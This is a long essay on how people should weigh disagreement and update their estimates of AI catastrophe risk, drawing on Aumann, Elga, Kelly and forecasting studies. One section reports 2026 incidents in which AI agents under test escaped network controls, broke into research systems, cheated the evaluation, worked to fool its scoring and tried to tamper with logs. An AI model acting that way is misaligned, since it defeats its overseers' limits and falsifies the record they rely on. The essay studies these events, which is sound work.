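The evidence for this explanation is less systematic than for the others. Rosenberg and colleagues drew it mainly from what participants wrote and said, and did not set out to measure worldviews. The most useful numbers come from questions about other people changing their minds. Among events that resolve by 2030, the sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group would learn most from alignment researchers becoming less worried. The concerned group would also learn something if the superforecasters changed their minds, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers did.

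Participants probably weren't planning to copy their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, but you can't assume this about people whose reasoning you think is faulty. The disagreement is still hard to resolve from outside, because each group can discount the other's change of mind for the same reason it discounts the other's current view.

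The two sides also wanted different kinds of answers from each other. Concerned participants looked for a specific flaw in the argument for AI risk and often heard that long-range predictions are unreliable. Sceptics asked how exactly an AI would kill everyone and often got a theoretical argument that it would find a way. Each reply makes sense to someone who already shares the standard of evidence behind it, but can look to the other side like a refusal to answer.

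## How far another informed person's disagreement should move you

By the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Each group had heard the other's arguments and was mostly unmoved. But each now knew that careful people had looked at much the same material and arrived at a very different number. Economists and philosophers have given precise but conflicting answers to the general question of how much such a disagreement should change someone's view.

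### A theorem against agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't have different credences in a claim once those credences are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because both people must know the two credences, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

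Suppose two people treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, because three heads in four tosses would also give 2/3. Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising and announcing their numbers until the numbers match.

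Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and Ana and Tom want the probability that it is in box 1 or box 4. Ana learns whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two, and Tom learns only whether it is in box 4. The ball is in box 1, so Ana says 1/2 and Tom says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's number in advance, but they still differ. Once Tom has said "1/3" aloud, though, he can be sure Ana knows the ball isn't in box 4. If she then repeats "1/2", he can rule out box 3, because she would have dropped to zero if the ball were there. He moves to 1/2 and they agree.

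The proof starts with the set of all situations that fit what is common knowledge between Ana and Tom. Ana's private information divides this set into groups, and her credence is the same in every group, so it is also the right credence for the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Tom's credence. Since they share a prior, the whole set has only one right credence, so theirs must be equal.

People arguing about AI don't meet these conditions, but some of the failures matter less than they seem to. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work that relaxes most of Aumann's assumptions. Two people needn't be certain that they have understood each other, because a small chance of misunderstanding justifies only a small gap between their estimates. They needn't be perfect reasoners, as long as some part of them treats their own hunches as data that could be wrong.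 The theory also implies that when one person gives an estimate, they shouldn't be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower. But any concerned participant in the study could have safely predicted that a sceptic would answer with a lower number.

The common prior is the assumption that does matter, and it clearly fails here, since the two sides had different starting points and kept them. Aumann saw that people who respect each other often still disagree, and thought this might be evidence against common priors. He didn't consider it conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias.

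### Favouring your own judgement

Cowen and Hanson then ask where different priors come from. They point out that human DNA is far too small to hold an opinion on every subject people argue about. It could hold a general belief that one reasons better than other people. Add some chance influences, such as a person's mood or how they first heard about a topic, and the result is an endless supply of disagreements. (Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, for one, varied with his mood.)

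People disapprove of this habit when they see it in others. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Most readers will find this funny rather than convincing. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are "dishonest". They mean that people break standards they hold others to, usually by deceiving themselves, not that people lie about their opinions.

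Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. A researcher might put the risk of extinction from AI at 20% but accept that she would have started near 0.1% if she had come to AI through forecasting tournaments instead of a safety reading group. She then needs a reason to think her route was more likely to lead to the truth.

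Two informed people who keep disagreeing may each have honest grounds for trusting their own starting point. An alignment researcher knows things about how training works, for example, and a forecaster has a record on other questions. Lasting disagreement is therefore a reason to suspect that people are flattering themselves, but it doesn't prove it. It would be better evidence if someone accepted a kind of reason from their own side and rejected the same kind from the other. The suspicion also applies equally to both sides, so neither can use it to show that only the other should change their view.

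### Peers and the restaurant bill

An epistemic peer is someone with equally good evidence and equally good judgement on the question. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the standard example. Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly, including a 20% tip. One works out in his head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first friend should become less confident in $43 and consider the two answers about equally likely.

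Christensen uses a medical case to challenge the view that both people can be reasonable. Two doctors have read the same records and discussed a very sick patient at length. One gives theory A a 65% chance and theory B 35%, and the other has the numbers reversed. If A is true, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. It seems wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment while admitting that her colleague's numbers are just as well supported as hers. Someone who wants a costly worldwide halt to AI because they put the risk at 20%, but grants that 0.12% is an equally rational reading of the evidence, is in a similar position. So is someone who opposes any costly precaution because they put the risk at 0.12%, but grants that 20% is equally rational.

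Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal-weight view, on which people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. The case that he and Christensen make for it comes down to roughly this:

1. Before you heard your friend's answer, you thought she was as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed.
2. Apart from the reasoning in dispute, nothing suggests which of you has slipped this time.
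3. Her reaching a different answer isn't itself evidence that she is the one who slipped.
4. So you should now think it equally likely that either of you is right.

Elga defends the third premise by showing that rejecting it leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose you and a peer disagree on 40 questions, nobody checks the answers, and you give yourself a 60% chance of being right each time. You would expect to have been right in 24 of the disputes and wrong in 16. You could then conclude that you are the better judge just from noticing that you disagree.

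The second premise requires you to judge the other person independently of your own reasoning on the point at issue. Christensen defends this requirement further in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011). You can discount a friend's total for the bill because she was drunk when she added it up, but not just because she got $45 and you got a different answer.

Elga admits that the view seems to have unwelcome results. If you have 99 peers, your own careful thinking gets one hundredth of the weight, so you might as well poll them. You might also have to give up your convictions on almost every controversial subject, though he denies that this follows.

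### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal-weight view because it leaves out the evidence the two people were arguing about. His alternative, the total evidence view, has these steps:

1. What you should believe depends on all the evidence you have.
2. After you compare notes with a peer, you have the original evidence plus two new facts, your first opinion and theirs.
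3. The new facts are evidence, because either of you may have misread the original evidence.
4. But the original evidence doesn't disappear, so whoever read it better should usually move less.

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, Ana says 20% and Tom says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, and Ana's correct reading of the evidence makes no difference. The problem is worse if both are wrong. If the evidence supports 30% and they say 70% and 90%, both will move to 80%. On the equal-weight view, that is now the reasonable credence for them, even though neither can give a good argument for it.

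Kelly still thinks Ana should move a little in the first case. He describes a mathematician who finds a genuine proof and shows it to her colleagues one by one, and each independently calls it unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain. If the whole profession's disagreement should shake her confidence, the first colleague's should shake it slightly. At the other extreme, if a friend says each person's share of a restaurant bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can ignore the answer however good the friend's record is.

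Kelly's view is hard to apply because Ana should hold firmer than Tom if she read the evidence correctly, as she did, but Tom also thinks he read it correctly. Kelly replies that people who compare notes can inspect each other's reasoning, much as someone could open up two thermometers that give different readings. That helps if they can recognise a mistake, which is often possible with a proof but often not when they disagree about how much weight to put on a long argument about the future.

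Kelly also holds that other people's opinions count for more when the original evidence is weak. Nobody has anything close to a proof about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so his view and the equal-weight view differ less on this question than they do in mathematics. Someone who prefers Kelly's view still has reason to move a good way toward informed people who disagree, if those people are really peers and reached their views independently.

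Another objection to the equal-weight view is that it undermines itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes it. If one philosopher is 90% confident in the view and an equally good philosopher is 10% confident, the view requires the first to drop to 50%. It is then hard to see why she should keep following a rule she only half believes.

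Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, answers by distinguishing between knowledge from reports and knowledge from direct acquaintance. Presumably, someone who can see for herself that the equal-weight view is correct has more to go on than two conflicting reports. Even if this saves the view, it doesn't help anyone keep their estimate of AI risk when others disagree, because nobody has direct acquaintance with the future.

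Christensen mostly accepts the consequence. In an interview with 3:16AM, he said he was much less confident in his position than he would be if all excellent epistemologists shared it, but admitted he was probably still a bit more confident than the position allows. This seems about right. The charge shows that a believer should hold the view with some doubt, but the view could still be true.

### Who is a peer about AI?

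The friends disagree only about the restaurant bill, and they have used a calculator to settle many similar questions. Ana and Tom have never checked an extinction forecast, and they disagree about more than the final number, including how fast AI will progress and how governments would respond.

This makes it hard for either to decide whether the other is a peer. Suppose they disagree on nine such questions, and Tom is 80% sure of each of his answers. He must then expect Ana to be right on fewer than two of the nine (9 × 20% = 1.8). By his estimate, she has poor judgement about AI. Ana can do the same calculation and reach the same conclusion about him.

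If Tom tries to be fair by judging Ana only on what they don't dispute, he has very little to go on. He knows that she is intelligent and forecasts elections well, but that tells him little about how well she judges the alignment of a superintelligence. So he has no good reason either to call her a peer or to deny that she is one. Refusing to call someone a peer is also a convenient way to avoid changing one's mind. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, from a discussion of a book on disagreement, warns that people who stand firm decide too often that their opponents were only apparent peers.

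Tom should at least not count his nine disagreements with Ana as nine separate mistakes. Most of them may come from a single disagreement, such as whether history is a good guide to AI. If he is wrong about that, he is probably wrong about most of the nine.

Peers are often easier to identify one premise at a time. An alignment researcher may know more than a forecaster about how training shapes a system and less about how governments behave in emergencies. She could keep her own estimate on training and move most of the way to the forecaster's on governments. This wouldn't settle the starting assumptions, but it would keep her from relying on a single judgement about who is cleverer for every premise.

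### Two ways to meet in the middle

If the two sides do accept each other as peers and agree to split the difference, they still have to decide how to calculate the middle. Kelly uses the arithmetic mean, so an atheist who gives the existence of God a 10% probability and an agnostic who gives it 50% should meet at 30%. For 0.12% and 20%, this method gives about 10%.

The other obvious choice is the geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used to combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts. Here the odds are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, so their geometric mean is √(1/832 × 1/4), or about 1 to 58, which is a probability of 1.7%. The table compares the two rules for Christensen's example of two weather forecasters, for the two medians, and for Riley and Claire from the adversarial collaboration.

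| Two credences | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 0.0000001% and 30% | 15% | 0.002% |

The arithmetic mean is right if you are sure one of the two people has the correct probability and think it equally likely to be either. Half of 0.12% plus half of 20% is about 10%. Another advantage is that if two people each split catastrophe into accidents and misuse, the averages for the parts add up to the average for the whole, which generally isn't true of the geometric mean.

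The case for the geometric mean is that evidence multiplies odds. Going from either median to 1.7% changes the odds by a factor of about 14, so each side treats the other's opinion as equally strong evidence. With the arithmetic mean, the concerned side halves its estimate while the sceptics multiply theirs by more than eighty. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people pool their views before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both sides see evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The arithmetic mean gives 36% if they average first and 28% if they update first, while the geometric mean gives about 8% either way.

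Each rule has a weakness that favours one side. The arithmetic mean barely depends on how low the lower number is, since replacing 0.12% with zero still gives 10%. A careful sceptic and a reckless one therefore have almost the same influence. The geometric mean gives anyone with an extreme number close to a veto, which is how Claire pulls Riley from 30% down to 0.002%. She could pull him lower still by adding more zeros after the decimal point, even without a reason.

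Which mean to use depends on the kind of error you think is behind the disagreement. The arithmetic mean makes more sense if one side's whole way of thinking about AI is mistaken and you can't tell which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if both sides are making noisy estimates from the same evidence and are about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. You could reasonably be unsure which of these applies. The two means differ by a factor of six, which is enough to change a decision about an expensive policy, so "I met them halfway" is incomplete unless you say which mean you used.

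Neither kind of average is right when people have separate evidence that points the same way. Suppose two doctors each start out 50% confident that a patient has a disease, run different tests and reach 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Both kinds of average leave them at 80%. But if the tests are independent, together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the doctors had read the same test result, 80% would be correct.

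### A hundred experts and a few sources

Whether a second opinion adds evidence depends on where it came from. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Students had heard the case for one side from teachers they admired. Kelly argues that if a student believes something because her teacher does, their two beliefs should count as one piece of evidence, even if she is wise to follow the teacher.

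The best-known argument for trusting large groups, Condorcet's jury theorem, has the same limit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the theorem as showing that a group's average view tends to move closer to the truth as the group grows, but only if its members' errors are uncorrelated.

The effect of correlation is larger than most people expect. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

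*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two independent ones. If *r* is only 0.1, they are worth about nine, and adding more experts could never raise that number above ten.

The right value of *r* for AI risk is hard to estimate because errors only show once the outcome is known, but there are good reasons to think it isn't small. Many of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had contacts in common, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who tend to start from base rates. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with observing that a shared habit like this matters even if the people have never met. If you know in advance that two people will respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement is only one piece of evidence.

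The estimates people hear about most are also a poor sample. Bostrom and colleagues show that the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, even when nobody is biased, and that the excess grows with the size of the group. By the same reasoning, the lowest estimate tends to be too low. So when an article contrasts an estimate of 99.99% with one near zero, both are probably among the least reliable available.

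Shared sources don't make an opinion wrong, and a survey of a thousand researchers still shows what those researchers think. But Kelly says that a handful of people who reach a belief independently can be better evidence for it than millions who took it from one another. The opinion of a sceptical biologist who became worried after independently working through the routes to a pandemic may be stronger evidence than another fifty signatures on an open letter. The same goes for an alignment researcher whose estimate of the risk drops to 1% while everyone else in the office stays at 20%.

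## What counts as updating on evidence

The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on it and finished with almost exactly the same estimate of the risk. That could be stubbornness, or it could be the right response to arguments they had already taken into account. Updating means changing a credence by as much as the evidence warrants, which is sometimes close to zero.

How much someone should change their confidence in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is above 1 if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true and below 1 if it is more likely when the claim is false. News that is equally likely either way should not change their confidence, however dramatic it is.

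A run of uneventful cases usually has a likelihood ratio just below 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about sending new weapons to Ukraine. In one, each new type has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and in the other it has no chance. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three new weapons pass without a strike should only drop from 50% to 48.5% on the dangerous theory. Similarly, if someone is evenly split between thinking that each new AI model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and thinking that it carries none, three quiet releases should barely change their view, but 35 should take them down to 33%. Someone who thinks the danger begins only with systems far beyond today's should learn nothing from the quiet run, because it is equally likely whether or not they are right.

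### An event and its absence can't both be support

Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and E some piece of news that may or may not arrive. P(H|E) is the probability of H once E has happened. Then:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

This averaging rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and the crux calculations in the 2023 study use it. It holds because E either happens or doesn't, so the two products cover the only two ways for H to be true. Today's credence is therefore an average of the two possible later ones and must lie between them, so if E would raise someone's credence, its absence must lower it.

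People break this rule easily. A worried researcher might say that an AI lying to its testers proves the danger, and that an AI with a clean record has learned to hide its lies. A sceptic might say that a contained accident proves safeguards work, and that a year without accidents proves they weren't needed. Both become more confident whatever happens. Carlsmith once overheard someone on the concerned side say they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning that only pure reasoning could reassure them.

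Good and bad test results needn't shift beliefs by the same amount, though. Suppose an AI with hidden goals has a 10% chance of revealing them in a round of tests, and a safe AI has a 2% chance of appearing to have them by accident. Someone who gives hidden goals a 20% probability should raise that to 56% after a bad result and lower it to 18.7% after a clean one. So MIRI can consistently say that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety, but not that it is no evidence at all, if it also counts bad behaviour as a warning.

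### Shifts you can see coming

Carlsmith noticed that each time a company released a much better model, many people who had been relaxed about AI risk became worried. This change is reasonable for anyone who didn't expect AI to improve so fast, but someone who did expect it should have been worried already.

He gives the example of a person who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should then be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% because the model isn't here yet, they are ignoring what they already believe about the future. The limits on later changes of mind are as tight for someone near 100% as for someone at 0.1%. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to their estimate ever falling to 99% or lower.

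It is sometimes reasonable to expect your estimate to move in a particular direction. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which you are floating down a river and are 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign a mile before the point where it would have been. You will probably see no sign, which would raise your estimate to 10%, but there is a one-in-five chance that you will see one and your estimate will fall to zero. A sceptic who expects very powerful AI, but thinks it will probably be safe, can likewise expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches. If their estimate jumps to 50% when the AI arrives exactly when they expected, either they have seen something else they didn't expect or their earlier estimate was wrong.

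The argument assumes that your later judgement will be better than your current one. Carlsmith admits that this isn't always true. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will overestimate the risk of a crash once they are on the plane, and shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have much more data. A sceptic could fairly reply that fear of an impressive machine is more like fear of flying, but then the sceptic should also distrust that fear when they feel it themselves.

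### How much an estimate should move

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a way to check whether someone changes their mind too much or too little without knowing what evidence they saw. They define two quantities for a person whose credence is *p*:

- Movement is the sum of the squares of all the changes in *p*.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

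For a rational person, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If their probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). This averages zero because the average *q* is *p*, by conservation of expected evidence.

Someone predicting whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, they drop to zero, and their movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, they go to 50% and then to either 100% or zero, and their movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals their initial uncertainty of 25% × 75%.

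If a question eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected movement over the whole period is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's starting probability. For a catastrophe by 2100, that is 0.16 for someone who starts at 20% and 0.0012 for someone who starts at 0.12%. The concerned person should therefore expect about 130 times as much movement as the sceptic.

The sceptic's expected total movement of 0.0012 is much larger than the movement we are likely to see, because nearly all of it comes from the one case in about 830 where the catastrophe happens and the estimate climbs to 100%. If the estimate falls straight to zero instead, the total movement is only 0.0012², or about 0.0000014. A sceptic who is right will therefore normally look as though they never changed their mind. Small shifts alone don't show that someone is stubborn or that they are listening, and Augenblick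 and Rabin prove that even tiny total movement on one question can't show that someone is irrational.

Too much movement is easier to detect. Someone who starts at 20% and swings between 10% and 50% as the headlines change adds 0.4², or 0.16, to their total movement with each swing, which is as much as they should expect for the rest of the century. A rational person has at most a 5% chance of making twenty such swings, and a tighter bound in the paper lowers the number of swings to fourteen.

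Updating too much seems to be the more common mistake. Augenblick and Rabin looked at over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence about extinction, so sceptics may have better reason to stay calm about it than it appears, though the same calm may be dangerous when strong evidence arrives.

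### When the same evidence drives people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people can logically become surer of opposing views after seeing the same evidence, though psychologists have often treated this as irrational. For example, two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so each concludes that a different player is better.

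If Alice and Bob agreed on how likely the position was under each hypothesis, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart only because a third factor (who is playing white) changes what the position means. When Jern and colleagues simulated situations with a suitable third factor and random probabilities, beliefs diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of them.

Jern and colleagues discuss a study of a dispute similar to the one about AI. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe industry and cared whether people contained them, while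 the opponents thought a safe industry wouldn't have breakdowns.

We can work through an AI version with Ana, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and Tom, who puts it at 50%. They agree on how likely an early accident is in each of four situations:

| | If catastrophe is coming | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Companies learn from accidents | 20% | 40% |
| Companies don't learn | 60% | 20% |

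If companies learn from accidents, an early one is a good sign, because the worst danger is a problem that stays hidden until it is too late to fix. If they don't, it is mainly evidence that the systems are hard to control. Ana is 90% sure that companies learn, and Tom is 90% sure that they don't. For simplicity, we assume neither thinks this depends on whether a catastrophe is coming. For Ana, the probability of an accident is 24% if a catastrophe is coming and 38% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.63. For Tom, the figures are 56% and 22%, a ratio of about 2.5.

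| | Before | After an accident | After no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Tom | 50% | 72% | 36% |

Both are updating correctly, provided they also accept the updates in the last column. An accident can reassure Ana only if a quiet year would have made her slightly more worried, and it can alarm Tom only if a quiet year would have reassured him. Anyone who treats an incident as evidence for their own view should be able to say what they would have thought if it hadn't happened.

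Ana and Tom couldn't have predicted that they would move apart, because a quiet year would have brought them closer together. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) thinks real people often can predict it. For example, someone may choose a book knowing which way its author's opinions will push them. Standard Bayesian theory counts such predictable shifts as irrational, but Dorst thinks they can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it's hard to know how to respond to it.

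Dorst's example is a word with missing letters. If you find letters that complete it, you can be certain that a solution exists, but if you don't, you may have overlooked one, so your confidence should drop only a little. If you start many such puzzles 50% confident that there is a solution, your average confidence will predictably rise, even though each attempt makes you more accurate on average. Dorst proves that, given a standard assumption about the value of evidence, predictable polarisation is rational only when the evidence is ambiguous in this way.

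Looking for flaws in an argument is similar. Finding a flaw is clear evidence against the argument, but failing to find one is ambiguous, because you may have missed it. An alignment researcher who spends years examining sceptical arguments will get good at finding their flaws, and a sceptic who examines the case for concern will get good at finding flaws in it. Their views will drift apart even though each search may be a sensible use of their time. Dorst's argument is a reason not to call the other side stupid. But someone who has noticed the drift can search their own side's arguments just as hard, and if they choose not to, ambiguity is a much weaker excuse for the drift.

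In biased assimilation, by contrast, people change their standard of evidence to suit the result. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed two supposed studies, one for and one against capital punishment, to 48 students who supported or opposed it. They argued that people accept congenial findings at face value and criticise unwelcome ones, so mixed evidence can leave both camps more convinced. Jern and colleagues reply that the students may have had honest reasons to think one of the studies was a fluke or the product of biased research, though they don't claim this happened. The effect may also be rarer than its fame suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later study, found that mixed evidence pushes moderate people to extremes only infrequently.

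The simplest safeguard is to judge a method before seeing its result. Someone who dismisses a laboratory test as artificial when a model resists shutdown should also dismiss it when a model complies.

### The agents that broke out of their tests

The AI incidents of 2026 are a useful test of these standards. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

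*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents, which were trying to get a good score, found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days on ways to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. The Decoder reports that Anthropic disclosed similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

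Both sides had already published relevant arguments. MIRI had expected capable AIs to get around obstacles, including those set by their makers. LeCun had expected failures that people could learn from, and Narayanan and Kapoor had relied on limited access and audits. None of these arguments included a probability for such an incident. The nearest numbers are the 2023 collaboration's forecasts on whether evaluators would find METR's three abilities (self-copying, acquiring resources and evading deactivation) by the end of 2030. The median concerned participant gave 25%, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

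The organisations involved later described the events in two ways. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's early statement that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. By late August, OpenAI had concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Sceptics may prefer the first description and worried readers the second, but the two are compatible. An agent can mean no harm and still ignore its makers' limits, which is roughly what MIRI had predicted.

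How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on the claim. It is strong evidence against the idea that current training reliably produces agents that stay within their instructions. It is little evidence either way on whether AI systems have lasting goals of their own, because the incident is about as likely if they do as if they don't. METR has asked companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. Finding the same motives in unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence of lasting goals.

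Both sides would have expected the recovery, so it is less informative than the delay before it. The behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. This is evidence against the hope that people will catch problems early, but it's hard to say how strong, partly because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026).

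The incident must affect the probability of catastrophe as a whole less than that of any one premise. In Carlsmith's chain of premises, it bears most directly on whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. He gave that premise 40%, so proving it would multiply his total by 2.5 if the other steps stayed the same. The superforecasters gave it 58%, so proof would multiply their total by 1.7. One incident in a hacking test, with safeguards turned down, is far from proof. A likelihood ratio of 2 for catastrophe therefore seems generous, and would move someone from 20% to 33%, or from 0.12% to 0.24%.

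It is also wrong to apply that ratio again for each new incident. Twelve incidents at a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 4,096, but if all twelve come from the same way of training agents, most of them add little evidence beyond the first.

The sceptics' 2023 answers suggest a similar shift. Suppose the incident makes the median sceptic think that evaluators are 30% likely to find the three abilities, instead of 1%. Based on those answers, their estimate should rise to 0.37% (30% × 1% + 70% × 0.10%) even before the evaluators report. That is more than three times their 2023 figure, but still far below 1%. This is only a guide, because medians needn't combine like one person's answers. A sceptic whose estimate hasn't changed since July should be able to explain why the incident didn't make that finding more likely, or why the finding would no longer worry them.

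### People who changed their minds

Carlsmith is the best-documented case of someone becoming more worried. His original 5% estimate, combined with his 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070, implied only about an 8% chance of disaster if they did arrive. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, so he raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. He was correcting an inconsistency in his own beliefs, not responding to new evidence. The correction was reasonable, but other people shouldn't count his change of mind as new evidence about AI.

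The clearest moves in the other direction came from the three concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration who cited the response of governments and the public. One of them lowered an estimate from 60% to 30%. That cuts the odds by a factor of 3.5, which is right only if such a response was 3.5 times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't. This is possible, but it's a lot to conclude from a few months of statements and early policies. The shift would also be too big if the participant had expected governments to respond eventually, because the 60% should then have already taken some of that response into account.

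Carlsmith doesn't want any of this to discourage people from changing their minds. If someone said 0.1% last year and now believes 10%, he thinks they should say "oops" rather than defend the old number to stay consistent.

A recent study measured such changes in an audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who estimated, both before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

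The median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. Twenty-nine people went up, six went down and 54 stayed in the same bracket. How much people had already heard about the subject made a large difference:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
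| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern could reflect good updating, since the arguments were new to the newcomers but the experts had already weighed them. It could also reflect persuasion by a skilled speaker, and there was no comparison group. The expert row is very weak evidence because only two people moved. A talk by a sceptic to a similar audience would help separate these explanations. If newcomers moved just as far down after that talk, they would mostly be following whoever spoke last.

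Some evidence suggests that the newcomers moved too far. Before the event, their estimates were about the same as everyone else's, but afterwards people who knew less tended to give higher estimates. Newcomers also gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares treat the rise in confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated, but a person who hears mainly one side of an argument for an hour will often feel surer too. The movement test can't settle whether the newcomers moved too far, because it never detects a mistake that starts from 50%, which is roughly where this audience began.

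The audience had chosen to attend, and may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker who was also one of the two people running the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems. They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the hypothesis that the event tended to push people upward over the hypothesis that upward and downward shifts were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the audience's views shifted, but it doesn't bear on whether AI is dangerous.

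## What credentials, interests and track records tell an outsider

Someone who can't judge the technical arguments about AI still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the general problem. A novice hears two experts contradict each other on a subject where the novice has no opinion worth relying on. Most of what the experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't check whether it is true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could still help:

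- how well each expert argues and answers the other
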